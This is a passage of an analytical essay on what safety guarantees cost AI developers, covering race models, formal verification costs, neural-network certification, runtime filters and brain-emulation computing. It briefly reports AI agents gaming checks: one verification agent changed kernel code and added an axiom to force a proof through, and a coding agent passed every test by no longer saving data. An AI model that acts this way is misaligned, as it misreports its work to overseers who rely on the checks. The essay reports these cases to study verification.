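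Gan measures how much another month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. At racing speed, one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without a prize for arriving first, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, even though it ignores the harm to its two rivals. Competition for the prize therefore accounts for most of the difference. This partly reflects the set-up, because Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies raced at the assumed speed. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are scenario inputs, not estimates, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

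Gan finds that when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing to safety does not make up for speed, since it lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A successful moonshot might reduce the risk more, because it would change the technology, which Gan holds fixed.

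Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

### Paying one player to be safe

A government could try to help a safer developer compete by paying for its computing. Jensen and colleagues model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its odds of avoiding disaster rise with the computing it devotes to safety. A parameter, θ, sets how much, if at all, those odds fall as its system becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds unless the developer devotes more computing to safety.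 If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

If developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the race between them safer only when θ is below a threshold, and makes it more dangerous when θ is high. The threshold is 1 if safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing spent on them. A moonshot could be valuable because a guarantee that held no matter how capable the AI it covered became would bring θ close to zero, so falling computing prices would make the race safer.

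Subsidising a single developer heavily enough can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because that developer can be careful and still win easily. But a modest subsidy can increase the total risk if the developer is only a little more concerned about safety than its competitors. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, explains that rivals who fall slightly behind may trade safety for performance. The summary suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

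### Turning cost into delay

In these models, players lose by being late, but a safe system might be ready on time and simply cost more to run. Because AI is getting cheaper so quickly, a higher cost can be expressed as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the safe system costs k times as much as its rival for the same score, it reaches the rival's present price after

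ln k / ln 13 years

A system that costs twice as much is about three months behind. One that costs ten times as much is about 11 months behind, and one that costs a hundred times as much is about 22 months behind.

These lags are shorter than the penalties might suggest. Roodman and Bye calculate that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. A safe system a hundred times as expensive as the later model would have cost four cents a question, still far less than o3.

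The estimated lag depends on how fast prices fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices were falling five- to tenfold a year, so a tenfold cost penalty is equivalent to a lag of 12 to 17 months. Prices fall fastest for abilities that have only just appeared. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later, so the same penalty could mean a lag of anywhere from six to 18 months. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Converting the penalty into a lag also works only if the safe system can reach the benchmark score at some price, and if the cost of checking its proofs falls as fast as the cost of running the AI.

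If both systems improve at the same rate, the safe one never catches up. Suppose both become 13 times cheaper each year and the safe one starts at ten times the price. A year later, it still costs ten times as much and offers what its rival offered at the same price 11 months earlier. It catches up only if its costs fall faster than its rival's. If progress slows for both, the same tenfold price gap means a longer lag. A permanent lag may not matter to a grid operator, who needs only a good enough system and can wait for the price to fall, but a trading firm competing against users of the newest AI would always be behind.

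A lag of this size would be easy to accept if everyone accepted it. A tenfold penalty would delay AI's benefits by about 11 months, and they would keep about 95 per cent of their value at Dalrymple's discount rate. By his condition, mutual restraint would be stable even if the accident risk were only about 5 per cent, provided that the safe system already existed and the players shared the benefits. But a player who adopted it alone would be about 11 months behind, and in Kokotajlo's fast scenario a 100-day delay is enough to lose.

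## What proofs cost in ordinary software, and how AI changes the price

Programmers have been proving ordinary programs correct for decades, and their records show how much work and running time a guarantee can add when the method works. People have to specify the program and find a proof once for each version, no matter how many millions use it. The proved program may also run slower than an unproved rival, which affects every user each time it runs.

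### What a proof covers

The function below finds the largest number in a list. The language is Dafny, which has a built-in verifier.

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= m
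  {
    if nums[k] > m { m := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the specification, which requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. The `requires` line limits this to non-empty lists. The `invariant` lines help the proof by stating what stays true on every pass through the loop, mainly that m is the largest number so far. For lists of every length, the verifier checks that the invariants hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the specification once the loop reaches the end of the list.

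The proof also depends on assumptions that are not stated in the code. The verifier must be sound, the compiler must translate the function faithfully, and the computer must work properly and have enough memory.

All the checking happens before the program runs, and the compiler then discards the specification and the invariants, so the proof adds no overhead at run time. But a programmer may choose a slower design because it is easier to prove correct. For example, Dafny's `int` can hold a whole number of any size, so programmers don't have to prove that a calculation never overflows, but arithmetic is slower than with the fixed-size numbers that processors handle directly.

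### Two proofs by hand

The classic figures for how much work proofs take date from before AI could write them. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware), whose developers published their main proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long. The group estimates that design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years in total. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the more common figure of 20 person-years, or between four and five hours of work for each proved line.

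The developers reported that the finished kernel performed about as well as other fast kernels of the same family. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that they designed the kernel to make the proof tractable. They later verified an optimised route for messages between programs, so they could keep that optimisation. They also proved that the kernel's binary correctly implements its C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

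CompCert, an optimising compiler for C, is the other landmark. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert rewrites programs to make them run faster, so its developers had to prove that these rewrites never change what a program does. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

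For seL4, nearly all of the penalty was expert labour. That was bearable for a small kernel that many products could share, but hardly for an application that changes every week.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

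Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They turned each test's expected behavior into a formal property of the compiled program, which Claude then proved in Rocq, a widely used proof checker.

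EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof for each of 239 test programs that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program should not touch, and an assertion is a check that programmers leave in the code.) The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

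These proofs establish much less than seL4's. They show that a program won't crash, but not that its output is correct, so an image library that decoded every photograph as a black square could pass. The proofs also leave out larger inputs and any function that the tests don't call. They assume that the program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and that it runs on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are notably more difficult to model, according to Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove, so 123 is not a success rate.

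In one case Claude did prove more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, matches its published standard. Here, too, people had already written down what the program should do.

### Success rates and prices

In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured what such proofs cost. They took 849 functions from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a storage system, and removed the proofs. The AI then had to prove that each function met its existing specification. In the normal version, it could use the statements of any lemmas (intermediate results) that human experts had used. The harder version removed these lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them.

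| Model and task | Proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a purpose-built agent, all tasks | 56% | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tasks | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, all tasks | 94% | $13.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without human lemmas | 87% | $52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without human lemmas, hardest project | 41% | $96 |

Opus 4.5 attempted all 849 tasks for about $11,600, or $13.65 each, far less than the cost of the years of expert work that such proofs used to need. But the price rose nearly fourfold when the AI had to break a problem into steps itself, and on one task it spent more than $500 and failed. These models are also a year old. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a newer system that chooses which parts of a proof to spend money on. It solved up to 100 per cent of the problems on two benchmarks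 and cost up to 30.9 per cent less than the strongest alternative.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4 again with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or roughly $100 to $200 per line of C. It divides the proof into 70,000 to 140,000 goals and prices each at $12.60, the average for an existing AI prover. The estimate assumes that the AI could prove every goal, but in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), an AI prover proved 51.67 per cent of the seL4 theorems it attempted.

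More recently, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify a whole kernel, the Unix-like xv6, in 102 days. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, so even if both of them worked on it every day, they spent about 15 minutes per line, less than a tenth of the figure for seL4. The proof is far longer, at 1.6 million lines, but nobody has to read it. The comparison with seL4 is loose because the theorems differ. For example, the xv6 proof covers the boot code and the compiled binary but does not show that programs keep making progress or that one program cannot spy on another.

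*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports a cost of under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus some rented computers. The subscription price probably understates the cost of the computing. The agents read 174.3 billion tokens (pieces of text), all but 2.5 billion of them from a cache. Those 2.5 billion alone would have cost $12,500 at Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million.

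Making proofs easier to produce might eventually also make programs run faster. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold by no longer saving the data, and still passed every test. An agent that had to prove each rewrite equivalent to the original could not make that change, so developers could let it optimise more aggressively.

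### What stays expensive

A checker can reject a bad proof but not a bad specification, which is how the sorting program that always returned an empty list could pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a high pass rate can be. When the team reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its output on a set of simple coding tasks. Yet 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separate specification. For most of the programs, acceptance meant little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. The team's own system requires a link to a separate specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

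The evidence on whether AI can write specifications is mixed. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 92 per cent of AI-written conditions for C functions preserved the intended behaviour. Only 31.4 per cent of the functions passed the verifier, mostly because the models lacked information about how the verifier works, a problem newer models may well fix. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They describe an AI translator that was given the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

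People can at least avoid reading every specification. In the xv6 project, most specifications serve only as steps towards a final theorem, and if one is wrong in a way that matters, the final proof fails. A person can understand that theorem. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design most of the abstractions behind the proof, a task they found the agents were "not at all good at". Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their long paper. One agent, stuck on a function with a bug it had not detected, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get its proof through. The project's automatic checks list every axiom that the final theorem uses, but a person has to read the list to catch this kind of cheating.

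A proof's assumptions about hardware have to be checked by testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor by running short programs on each and checking that the model allowed the results. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model. These tests cover a finite number of cases, so the proof ultimately depends on the same sort of evidence that developers have for mainstream AI. The assumptions beneath a proof can be wrong. An AI agent ran lean-zip, a verified compression program, more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

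A proof also applies only to the version of the code it was written for. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to prove a function again after every edit. But re-proving 20 functions a day at $13.65 each would cost $273, less than an American programmer typically earns in a day, and AI prices are falling several-fold a year. Changes that affect the whole proof are a bigger problem. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to keep track of the current processor core throughout their proof, it began rewriting every specification and never converged.

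### From proved software to proved AI behaviour

Cheaper proofs help most with the parts of a guaranteed-safe system that are ordinary software, such as the proof checker, the backup controller and the operating system they run on. Progress in mainstream AI has already changed Dalrymple's former programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he expected mainstream models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. The programme widened its tools to cover software and hardware, and its leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown a decade earlier that verified software could be meaningfully secure. A moonshot that can use its rivals' best models to search for proofs avoids one cause of delay.

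But a gatekeeper may need a new proof for every action, which turns a one-time cost into a running cost. The grid controller described earlier makes 288 decisions a day. If proving each plan safe took Opus 4.5 as much effort as an average task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the proofs would cost about $3,900 a day. Each proof would also take 15 minutes, but the controller has to make a decision every five minutes. Engineers could avoid this by proving once that a small program judges every possible plan correctly. Approving a plan would then take only a quick calculation. But that works only if they can express safety as a formula, such as a limit on the load of a power line.

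For most of what people want from AI, nobody has a formal specification. The library proofs took their specifications from existing tests and a published standard, but no test or standard defines harmless advice. Suppose specification and modelling make up a fifth of the cost of a verified program, but nine-tenths of the cost of a guarantee about an AI adviser. Free proofs would then cut the cost of the program by 80% and the cost of the guarantee by only 10%.

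## What a safety guarantee would cost an AI system

The owner of a robot that carries goods around a warehouse might want several kinds of guarantee. One could cover the neural network that interprets the camera's pictures, so that slight noise never makes it mistake a person for an empty aisle. Another could cover the robot's actions, so that it never moves too fast to stop in time. A third could cover something an AI produced before the robot started work, such as the code that controls the brakes.

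The penalty for a safety guarantee differs between systems. An image network that people can verify is usually less accurate, which affects every picture it processes. A guarantee about actions reduces performance whenever the system refuses an action that would have been safe. Verified brake code takes time and computing to produce, but can then run about as fast as unverified code.

### Guarantees about a network

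A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. *Bound propagation* calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole range of inputs, whereas testing checks only particular inputs.

Take a network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

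```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 0.5)
output = a − b
```

Suppose the output is a steering correction that must never exceed 0.8. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Since a lies between 0 and 1, and b lies between 0 and 0.5, the method gives an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1 on the output. This is above 0.8, so the proof fails, even though the network is safe. The bound is too high because it combines the largest a, which requires x to be 1, with the smallest b, which requires x to be 0.5 or less.

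A verifier can fix this by splitting the range. The output is at most 0.5 when x is between 0 and 0.5, and at most 0.75 when x is between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 0.75 and 1. All three limits are below 0.8, so the property holds. The verifier could also keep formulas instead of numbers. Since a equals x, and b is never less than x − 0.5, the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is its true maximum.

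The best tools combine both techniques, but splitting can take a great deal of computation, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. Developers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that their tools will fail to approve some safe networks.

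Developers can make a network easier to verify by accounting for such bounds during training. Researchers often use sets of small photographs to measure how much performance a network loses through this *certified training*. The verifier tries to prove that the network will still give the right label if every colour value in a photograph changes by up to a fixed amount. *Certified accuracy* is the share of photographs for which the proof succeeds. The figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per photograph.

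| Photographs and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step out of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

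CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Networks trained without certification have classified more than 95 per cent of them correctly for years. Guaranteeing a network against barely visible changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten points, and the guarantee covers at most two-thirds of them. If the permitted change is four times as large, the loss is nearly 40 points. Other techniques may do better at that level. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the state of the art there is a group of methods that limit how sharply a network's output can change.

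A guarantee can also make a system slower. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the methods with the highest certified accuracy use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that is nine to 12 times faster than these but certifies fewer photographs.

Part of the penalty comes from the verifier rather than the network. Widening the first network in the table improved its ordinary accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many photographs. If it had proved all the unfinished cases, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, 74.6 per cent against 72.6.

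Better verifiers would therefore reduce the penalty, and AI can now help to write them. In VNN-COMP, research teams enter programs that try to prove or refute properties of a shared set of networks. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, with Claude Code in two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the winner solved 3,164. Small networks are now fairly easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 questions about networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, verification took days for some and never finished for others.

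Frontier models are far beyond this scale. The largest network entered in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which was also the largest in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Open language models reached a trillion parameters in 2025, about 7,000 times as many. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies only individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and only for small changes around particular inputs.

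Proving something about a language model for every possible input is harder still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. It recommends proving properties only for sets of inputs that formal rules can describe. It also argues against limiting how sharply the whole model's output can change, because the model would lose the focused attention it needs for step-by-step procedures.

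### Guarantees about actions

Even a perfectly verified camera network would not stop the robot from driving into a shelf. Engineers often guarantee what a machine does with a *certificate function*, which assigns a number to every state the machine can be in. A *Lyapunov function* works like energy. If every step reduces it, the machine must settle where it is lowest, as when a drone comes to a steady hover. A *barrier function* is positive in a safe region, and the controller never takes a step that would make it negative. For the warehouse robot, this function could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the robot needs to stop.

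Engineers can work out this function by hand for a simple robot, but for more complicated machines a neural network can learn it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that trains the network on samples of the machine's behaviour. A solver then uses a full mathematical model of the machine to check that the certificate's conditions hold in every state. The same approach can produce a controller that provably meets the specification.

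Because the conditions have to hold everywhere, researchers have mostly worked with very small systems. One VNN-COMP benchmark, Cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. If a solver divided each variable into ten intervals, it would have a million combinations to check with six variables and 10^50 with 50 variables. Three tools solved the whole benchmark, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. A learned certificate can evidently be wrong despite its training. The scores count only proofs and counterexamples, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether a certified controller performs worse than an ordinary one.

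A *runtime filter*, such as the gatekeeper, checks each action just before the machine takes it. Suppose the warehouse robot can see two metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a robot moving at speed v needs v²/(2d) metres to stop, where d is how quickly its brakes slow it down. On a dry floor, d is 4 metres per second squared, so the robot can safely travel at up to 4 metres per second. On a wet floor, d is only 1, and the safe limit is 2 metres per second.

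If a robot's safety filter has no data on whether the floor is wet, it has to block every speed above 2 metres per second. On a dry floor, where 4 metres per second would be safe, the robot makes about half as many deliveries as it could. If the owner adds a sensor that detects water, and the floor is dry 90 per cent of the time, the average speed rises to 3.8 metres per second. This cuts the penalty from 50 per cent to 5, but the guarantee now also depends on the sensor. Faster proofs would not have helped, because the speed limit was low for lack of information about the floor.

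### Guarantees about what an AI produces

An untrusted AI can also make something that people check before they use it, such as a program or a chip design. The AI can search for a solution for as long as its owner will pay for, because the search ends before the product is in use.

The check is cheap when the AI supplies the right evidence. Suppose a verifier has to show that no numbers x and y satisfy all of these conditions:

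```
x + y ≤ 2
x ≥ 1
y ≥ 1.5
```

Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 2.5, which contradicts the first. The evidence is an instruction to add them. With thousands of conditions, a computer may take a long time to find which ones to combine and how to weight them, but a checker given the weights only has to multiply and add.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains how researchers used this principle to check the results of Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. Marabou splits a problem into cases and supplies weights for each one. The checker is small enough for people to verify formally, whereas verifying a mature network verifier would be close to infeasible. Such checks are useful because verifiers make mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Checking takes little computation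 compared with the search, but the checker still has to go through every case, even if there are a million. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet have such checkers, which would first need libraries of formalised probability theory.

Chip design shows that a formal guarantee may have little effect on the product the buyer gets. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a neural network to serve as evidence that a hardware design always meets its specification, then checks that evidence formally. The paper reports that the method was very effective on 194 standard problems compared with existing academic and commercial tools. The network isn't part of the finished chip, so the chip runs as fast as it would have without the proof.

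Dalrymple and colleagues give another example, in which an AI translates old programs from C into Rust. The old program supplies much of the specification, because the new one has to do the same thing. But the guarantee covers only the translation. It doesn't make the AI itself any safer, and the AI could still hide a fault in anything the specification leaves out, such as how long the program takes to handle a password.

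Public research money has moved towards this kind of guarantee. In its revised programme thesis, ARIA redirects £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA also now thinks timely international agreement on using gatekeepers is less likely.

### Which tasks people can specify

All these guarantees require someone to state formally what counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A robot's speed limit is at level 3, along with other hand-written rules about limited properties.

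Conversation is much harder to specify, as one of VNN-COMP's benchmarks illustrates. It covers two kinds of question that users ask chatbots, medical queries and whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers collected many rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained all the rewordings. The verifier tries to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters recognises every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or the chatbot's answer.

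A developer might instead try to guarantee that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. Developers could also try to learn a specification from people's choices, but most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences, no matter how much they collect. A simpler measure that usually correlates with safety may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. For example, an AI manager that has to keep reported accidents below a limit could discourage employees from reporting them.

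The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. Nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but engineers can state formally that a car must not hit one. Similarly, a company could require its AI manager to spend no more than $10,000 a day and never open personnel files. Those limits would be useful, but they wouldn't ensure that the manager treats people fairly or gives its employer honest advice. In research, a checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that an experiment addressed the right question.

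The need for specifications may limit the market for guaranteed-safe AI more than its speed or price does. If customers can write adequate specifications for only a fifth of the work they pay AI to do, even a free and instant guarantee would leave four-fifths of the market to mainstream systems. If income is proportional to the amount of work, the safe design in Dalrymple's game would earn at most 20 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn during the years of restraint. Falling prices would offset a tenfold price penalty in about a year, but they would not help with tasks that nobody can specify.

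Progress in AI could still enlarge that fifth. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. They also argue that other approaches to safety face the same difficulty, because developers always have to formalise what they want an AI to optimise. That is true of the research problem, but it does less to make the safe system competitive in the market, because mainstream developers can train a model on people's ratings and sell it even if those ratings only roughly capture what people want.

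### When the model of the world is wrong

Suppose someone spills oil in the warehouse, and the robot's brakes now slow it by only 0.5 metres per second squared. At the filter's cautious limit of 2 metres per second, the robot needs four metres to stop but can see only two. It crashes because the model included water but not oil, even though the proof contains no error.

Sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI see its reliance on a model of the world as its main weakness. In a VNN-COMP benchmark about controlling a drone, for example, a small neural network approximates the equations of flight, so a proof of stability applies to that approximation and not directly to the drone. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They also note that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic,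 because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

Monitors and backup controllers, like those for the power grid, are a partial remedy. A monitor on the robot could detect that it was slowing down less than expected and switch to a more cautious backup. This would prevent a crash if the robot first braked gently on the oil with plenty of room ahead, but not if it already needed its full braking power. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising the AI for only a short period at a time. The verifier then has a shorter period to cover, but the owner has to pay for repeated checks and stop the system if one fails.

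A broader objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason for regulators to prefer guarantees, since they can challenge assumptions that the developer has written down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a dangerous AI needs only one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's understanding of the world could also be accurate but in a form that people can't inspect.

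Their remaining reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. This protects the guarantee but increases the penalty, especially when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest requiring the system to be safe for all behaviour within a range, which is how the grid model treated demand.

In the warehouse, that could mean assuming someone may step out from between the shelves half a metre ahead. The safe speed would then fall from 4 to 2 metres per second on a dry floor, and from 2 to 1 on a wet one. A robot could still be worth using at those speeds. But an AI that advises people or negotiates with them would have to allow for everything they might do in response, so its filter might block most of what makes it useful.

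## What it would cost to run an emulated human brain

A company could describe a problem to an emulated person in ordinary language, as it would to an employee, and leave whatever it could not define to that person's judgement. This would avoid the need for a formal specification, which is the main limit on guaranteed-safe AI, but somebody would first have to copy a brain in enough detail and then pay to run the copy.

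Researchers would have to scan the brain, work out how its neurons compute and change, and run the resulting program. The first two steps are mostly one-off costs, while users would pay for each hour the program runs.

### Scanning the brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other across junctions called synapses. To map this wiring, researchers photograph thin slices of a dead brain and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that photographing a whole human brain at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes a decade.

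Expansion microscopy could be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its width, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes show only in shades of grey. The sceptical memo mentioned earlier, posted online in 2026, puts the cost of this method at about $4 billion, with 16,000 microscopes working for a year. That assumes somebody can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best existing tissue preparation. Maximilian Schons, writing for Asimov Press, extrapolates from the mouse to about $100 billion for a first human map and tens of billions for each later one.

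### Working out how neurons change

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how a neuron responds to its inputs or how its connections change with experience. Researchers understand a neuron's electrical response fairly well. It takes milliseconds, and the equations that describe it have held up for decades. They understand learning much less well. As the brain learns, synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones grow over days and weeks. These changes depend on poorly understood chemistry inside the cell.

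The rules by which synapses change are also hard to observe, because microscopes sharp enough to show a synapse's full structure destroy the tissue. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million such measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows how many are needed. Without these rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories, which would make it a poor adviser.

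### How much computing a brain needs

Estimates of the computing power needed depend mainly on how much biological detail must be simulated. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed levels of detail and the computing power each would require, from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Most participants at the workshop that led to the roadmap expected the necessary level to lie between the spikes of individual neurons and the chemistry of their metabolism.

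Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second for doing the brain's work without necessarily copying its mechanisms. The table compares these figures with the memo's and converts each into Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second of the kind that brain simulation needs. It is much faster at the dense matrix arithmetic used in language models, but simulated neurons cannot use the part of the chip that does this arithmetic.

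| What the program computes | Operations per second | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's tasks, by any method | 10^15 | 15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Neurons in five parts, with detailed synapses (the memo) | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 |
| Electrical activity throughout each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 150 million |
| Metabolism as well | 10^25 | 150 billion |

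A 2025 forecast estimated that the world's AI chips would have the computing power of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If an emulation has to simulate every detail of the brain's electrical activity, all of those chips together could not run one person at normal speed.

### From operations to dollars

The memo contains the most complete public estimate of the running cost. Its author, who wrote it with Claude Opus 4.6, claims the ideas as their own and edited the main text extensively. But most of the arithmetic is in appendices that Claude largely wrote, so the calculations need checking.

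The calculation begins with a program that updates everything 10,000 times a second:

```
neurons:   86 billion   × 3.45 million = 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second
synapses:  170 trillion × 80,000       = 1.36 × 10^19
total:                                   1.4 × 10^19
```

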